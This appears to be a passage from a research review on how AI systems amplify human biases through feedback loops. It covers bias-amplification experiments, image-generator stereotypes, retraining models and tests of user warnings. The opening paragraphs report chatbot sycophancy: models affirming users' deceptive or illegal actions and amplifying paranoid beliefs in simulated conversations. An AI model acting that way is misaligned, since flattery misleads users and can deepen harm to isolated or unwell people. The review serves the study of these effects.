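Chatbots often support their users. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with a user, usually at the expense of accuracy. Across 11 models, AI systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. Sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair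 conflicts. People still preferred and trusted those answers, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep them.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains how a chatbot's agreement with a user could build on itself. Many developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that confirm what they believe, so the chatbots learn to validate users' beliefs. That validation strengthens a user's belief, the user expresses it more strongly, and the conversation so far pushes the chatbot's next answer further in the same direction. The researchers call this "bidirectional belief amplification" and worry most about users who are isolated or mentally unwell.

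They illustrated it with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. The simulated user's paranoia increased the chatbot's, and vice versa. The simulations show how a chatbot can adapt to what it reads, but not how a person would respond, because no real users took part.

A sycophantic chatbot gets its bias from the person it is talking to. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, the bias came from an earlier group of people, and the AI gave the same answers however its user responded. A biased but authoritative AI would pull all its users the same way, whereas a sycophantic one could push each of them further in their own direction and leave their average view unchanged.

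Dohnány and colleagues cite the 2024 experiments as evidence that biased AI can influence human judgement, but note that the systems tested were not chatbots. Hopkins and colleagues cite the same experiments as support for feedback loops more broadly. These later studies bear on how far Sharot's argument extends, but none of them repeated the face or moving-dot task from the 2024 experiments.

A chatbot's perceived authority may matter even when it only agrees with the user. Dohnány and colleagues point to a study in which how much people shifted their beliefs on general knowledge questions was more closely related to how intelligent they thought chatbots were than to how conscious they thought them. Agreement from a source that seems knowledgeable also looks like confirmation. Suppose a user with a typical error of 20 points hears their own estimate back from an AI that they credit with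 a typical error of 10. If they assume the AI reached that estimate independently, they will put the typical error of the shared answer at about 9 points. But if the AI merely repeated their view, the error is still 20, so they think their unchanged answer is more than twice as precise as it is. Had they thought the AI was only as accurate as they are, they would have put the error at about 14.

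## Generated images, retraining and advice to developers

The network in the face task was about five times as biased as the people whose answers it was trained on. This increase in bias during training is the first half of Glickman and Sharot's feedback loop.

### How training enlarges a bias

The network learned from 5,000 human answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and then gave that answer for 65% of 300 new arrays. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot retrained it on three other sets of answers. One set was entirely correct. In another, they switched 3% of the correct answers so that 53% were "more sad". The last set was random, again with 53% "more sad".

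| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels (points) | Accuracy of the network | Bias of the network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Human answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random, with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate. With random labels, it grew to 50 points, which means the network answered "more sad" every time.

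Simple arithmetic explains the difference. If the labels are random, the faces contain no information about them, and all the network can usefully adjust is how often it answers "sad". If it does so on a share *q* of the arrays, the share of labels it matches is

0.53*q* + 0.47(1 − *q*) = 0.47 + 0.06*q*

Answering "sad" half the time matches 50% of the labels. Answering "sad" 53% of the time, the same share as in the labels, matches 50.2%, and always answering "sad" matches 53%. Training favours whatever matches more labels, so it pushes *q* up to 1. When the labels are mostly correct, always answering "sad" still matches only 53%, while judging the faces matches over 90%.

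Human answers fall between these extremes. Suppose people call a slightly happy array "sad" 52% of the time. A network that matches as many answers as possible will call arrays like that one "sad" every time, turning a narrow human majority into a consistent error. On clearly happy arrays, people's bias toward "sad" is too weak to change the majority answer. This would explain why the network's bias grew to 15 points rather than 50.

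By this reasoning, both noise and bias in the training data contribute to the amplification. More accurate labels would reduce it even if they were still slightly biased. Collecting more labels of the same quality would not, because they would only make it clearer which arrays most people call "sad".

People who learned from the same answers did not amplify the bias, even when a supplementary experiment rewarded them for predicting other participants' responses. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people may be less sensitive to small biases in data than a network is.

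Like this small network, language models often amplify bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies typically find stronger biases in the models' output than in their training data or in the people who produced it. The paper adds that models show some biases with no obvious origin in the data, such as a preference for text written by other language models. Cleaner data would therefore help, but probably would not be enough.

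### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator already in wide use that works from written descriptions. They asked it for headshots of a financial manager, and 85 of the 100 images they collected showed White men. According to the official figures they cite, men of all races make up only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States.

They then randomly assigned 100 people to two equal groups. On each of 100 trials, participants saw six faces (a White man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman) and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then viewed the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over 100 trials. The other group viewed fractals, which are abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the first task.

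The first group picked White men 32.36% of the time before seeing the images, about twice the rate expected by chance, and 38.20% of the time afterwards. Asian women's share fell from 20.24% to 17.14%, which accounts for more than half of that increase. In the control group, the share for White men did not change significantly, going from 28.42% to 27.28%. The difference between the two groups' changes was about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

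The experiment shows that a skewed set of AI images can shift people's judgements, but not that perceived authority caused the shift. Everyone who saw the headshots knew that AI had made them. Glickman and Sharot did not show the same pictures to another group and present them as, for example, photographs from a company website. They also did not show anyone a balanced set of headshots. Three hundred glimpses of mostly White men might have had the same effect wherever people thought the pictures came from.

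The change is also harder to call a bias here than in the face task. Glickman and Sharot concede that the question has no definitive correct answer, though they argue from demographic data that people should not answer "White man". Participants may have treated the pictures as evidence about who holds the job, which would be reasonable if the pictures were a representative sample, but they were far from representative.

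The 85% figure comes from one prompt and one model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022. Current image generators may produce a different mix. The effect on viewers depends on how skewed the pictures are, so the size of the shift in this experiment is a poor guide to newer systems' effect on viewers.

### The snowball effect

Glickman and Sharot warn of "a snowball effect where small errors in judgement escalate into much larger ones". In their face task, a model trained on people's answers became more biased than those people were, and it then made new people more biased. The researchers did not train a second model on the new people's answers, so they did not test whether the bias keeps growing from one round to the next. In the moving-dot and Stable Diffusion experiments, they tested only how the models affected their users.

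The figures from the face task suggest when a snowball could form. The first group leaned 3.1 points towards "more sad", and the people advised by the network learned a bias of 6.4 points, about twice as much. If every further round doubled the bias again, it would soon reach its maximum. But a developer may also train the next model on answers from people who have not used the AI. Suppose that these make up three-quarters of the data and have a constant bias of 3 points. If *b* is the bias in one round's training data, the bias in the next round's is

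0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2*b*

The bias starts at 3 points, rises to 3.75 and then to about 4.1, and levels off at 4.5. If at least half of the data came from people influenced by the AI, the bias would keep growing until it hit the ceiling.

The doubling comes from a single round and might not repeat. It also seems to depend partly on what people believe about the adviser. Participants who thought that the AI's answers came from a person learned 3.85 points of bias, only about 1.25 times the first group's. If that difference is real, perceived authority would make bias grow faster, but it would not be the only cause of the growth.

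*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes the full loop as established and concludes that each new model embodies these distortions "more deeply than the last", which is a stronger claim than the face task supports.

### Studies of the closed loop

Most research on the closed loop uses mathematical models or simulations, and these do not always predict runaway growth. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender system whose decisions change the outcomes it later learns from. A positive decision makes a positive outcome 20% more likely, and a negative decision makes it 20% less likely. The first model is unbiased, but as the system retrains, its errors grow for about 10,000 steps and then level off, with estimates about 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for the other.

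Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) show in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* that a loop can also improve judgement. They consider a company that retrains its model on the decisions people make with the model's help. The next model learns from better data if people improve on the current model's suggestions, but it gets worse if they make those suggestions worse. The process stops when people's assisted decisions are exactly as good as the model's own, which can happen well short of the best possible answer.

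To estimate where this might lead, Sühr and colleagues had 1,408 people each solve ten knapsack problems, in which the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Models of varying quality suggested solutions. People improved on many of the models, but they sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one suggested, even though the two were fairly easy to compare. From these results, the researchers calculated that with repeated retraining, solutions would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. They did not carry out the retraining, and their theory assumes that each new model perfectly reproduces people's assisted decisions, so it leaves out the amplification that Glickman and Sharot found in training.

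*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) includes trust explicitly in its model. A group of people and one AI try to estimate the same quantity. Each person combines their own noisy measurements with the AI's estimate, which is based on everyone's current beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

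Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false answer whenever

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Below that threshold, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth. With 100 people and one AI, the group crosses the threshold once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. The researchers note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking and other outside information can move beliefs back towards the truth.

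Nobody in this model starts with a bias. The measurements are correct on average, and the false answer comes from early random errors that the loop locks in. The model thus supports the idea that trust in an AI can sustain a shared error, but through a different mechanism from the one in the face task.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in real conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions and stayed lower, though in some cases variety increased over time. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version may also change who uses the system and for what, and less variety does not necessarily mean more bias.

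Other studies run repeated rounds but leave out either the people or the retraining. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), language models train for ten generations on text written by the previous generation, without people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites two experiments that mixed people with AI. In one, where networks of participants revised stories, AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. The other found preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarized in mixed networks. People may therefore weaken some of these feedback loops.

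Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a different danger, in which good advice leaves people with less reason to learn. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as one's tolerance for risk. The effort of learning produces both kinds, and the general kind adds to a stock that everyone shares. An AI that gives accurate personal advice makes that effort less worthwhile. Each person decides better today, but the shared stock shrinks, and it can disappear if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort.

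This model does not cover the spread of bias, because its users weigh the AI's advice correctly and the advice has no hidden bias for them to adopt. The collapse happens because users put in less effort, not because they see the AI as an authority. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI systems that generate their own data. If that data cannot fully replace human learning, the collapse can still happen, but some general knowledge remains.

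In their model, people's long-run welfare is generally highest at an intermediate level of AI accuracy, so the researchers suggest that regulators might deliberately make personal advice less precise. The moving-dot task could not detect a long-run loss from more accurate AI, because it measured improvement over a short session and participants had to keep making their own estimates.

### Advice to developers

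Glickman and Sharot's main practical suggestion is to reduce bias in the AI itself. They reason that, because people's judgement improved when working with an accurate algorithm, a less biased system might make its users less biased too. They also write that developers have a "heightened responsibility" in designing and deploying AI, because a system's effects include what its users learn from it.

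Developers would need to check the training labels and measure how users change. Sühr and colleagues recommend that companies verify human decisions before training on them, for example by asking outside experts to confirm diagnoses or by following up patients. They also warn against judging a model by how well it matches people's decisions. The face network scored 69% on that measure, but its true accuracy was 66%. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that tests on a fixed dataset miss the bias that builds up once a system learns from its users' responses.

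Experiments on stereotypes give some support to fixing the system. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people across four experiments to choose character traits that fitted photographs of strangers. Participants working alone tended to choose traits that matched gender stereotypes. Stereotypical recommendations that they believed came from an AI strengthened this tendency, while recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed it.

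The recommendations reversed stereotypes less strongly than they reinforced them. In the second of two experiments with unexplained recommendations, participants took on 46% of the available bias when the advice matched stereotypes and 29% when it contradicted them. People may therefore resist a corrected system more than one that confirms what they already think, although explanations written by GPT-3.5 made the contrary advice more persuasive. Reversing a stereotype also leaves people with a bias in the other direction, so developers who want accurate judgements would have to aim for neutral advice. Allan and colleagues measured choices while the recommendations were on the screen and did not test whether the change lasted.

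Glickman and Sharot's concern about children, whose knowledge is still flexible, is a reason for caution, but their own experiments did not test it.

### Do warnings help?

Glickman and Sharot also propose making people more aware of the biases that AI can induce, which they say "should be tested". Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute have since tested a related measure, using a task they first developed at the University of Deusto in Spain.

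In the original experiments, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants decided whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice except on one type of sample, where it was always wrong. In the second experiment, people with the AI misclassified 35% of those samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the AI's help ended, the figures were 18% and 5%. People who had used the AI also tended to extend its error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

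Practice without the AI did not protect participants from its mistakes. In the third experiment, some participants did the task alone first and made errors on only 7% of the critical samples. Their error rate rose to 37% when the AI began to advise them. About 81% of all participants in that experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

The 2026 experiments added warnings. In the first, telling people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced their errors on the critical samples from 29% to 13% while the AI was advising them. When people were given the equivalent information that 80% were correct, the error rate was 20%, not reliably different from the rate among people told nothing. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes roughly halved the errors, both while the AI was helping and afterwards.

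The third experiment, with 243 people, was less encouraging. It repeated the general warning and added a group that worked without AI throughout.

| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| AI and a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warning barely reduced errors while the AI was giving advice. After the advice stopped, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the group that had never used AI, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over. However, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that the warning worked. Across the three experiments, warnings seem to help somewhat, but they do not reliably return people to the level they would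 have had without AI.

A warning may also have less effect when users cannot easily check the AI's answer. Participants could easily check it in this task, but not with faces shown for half a second. They were warned that an AI can be wrong, which most noticed anyway, but not that its errors could change their own later judgements. The warnings therefore did not quite test what Glickman and Sharot proposed.

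Warnings can also make people too distrustful. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. They advise developers to match warnings to a system's real accuracy and state how often it is wrong instead of how often it is right.
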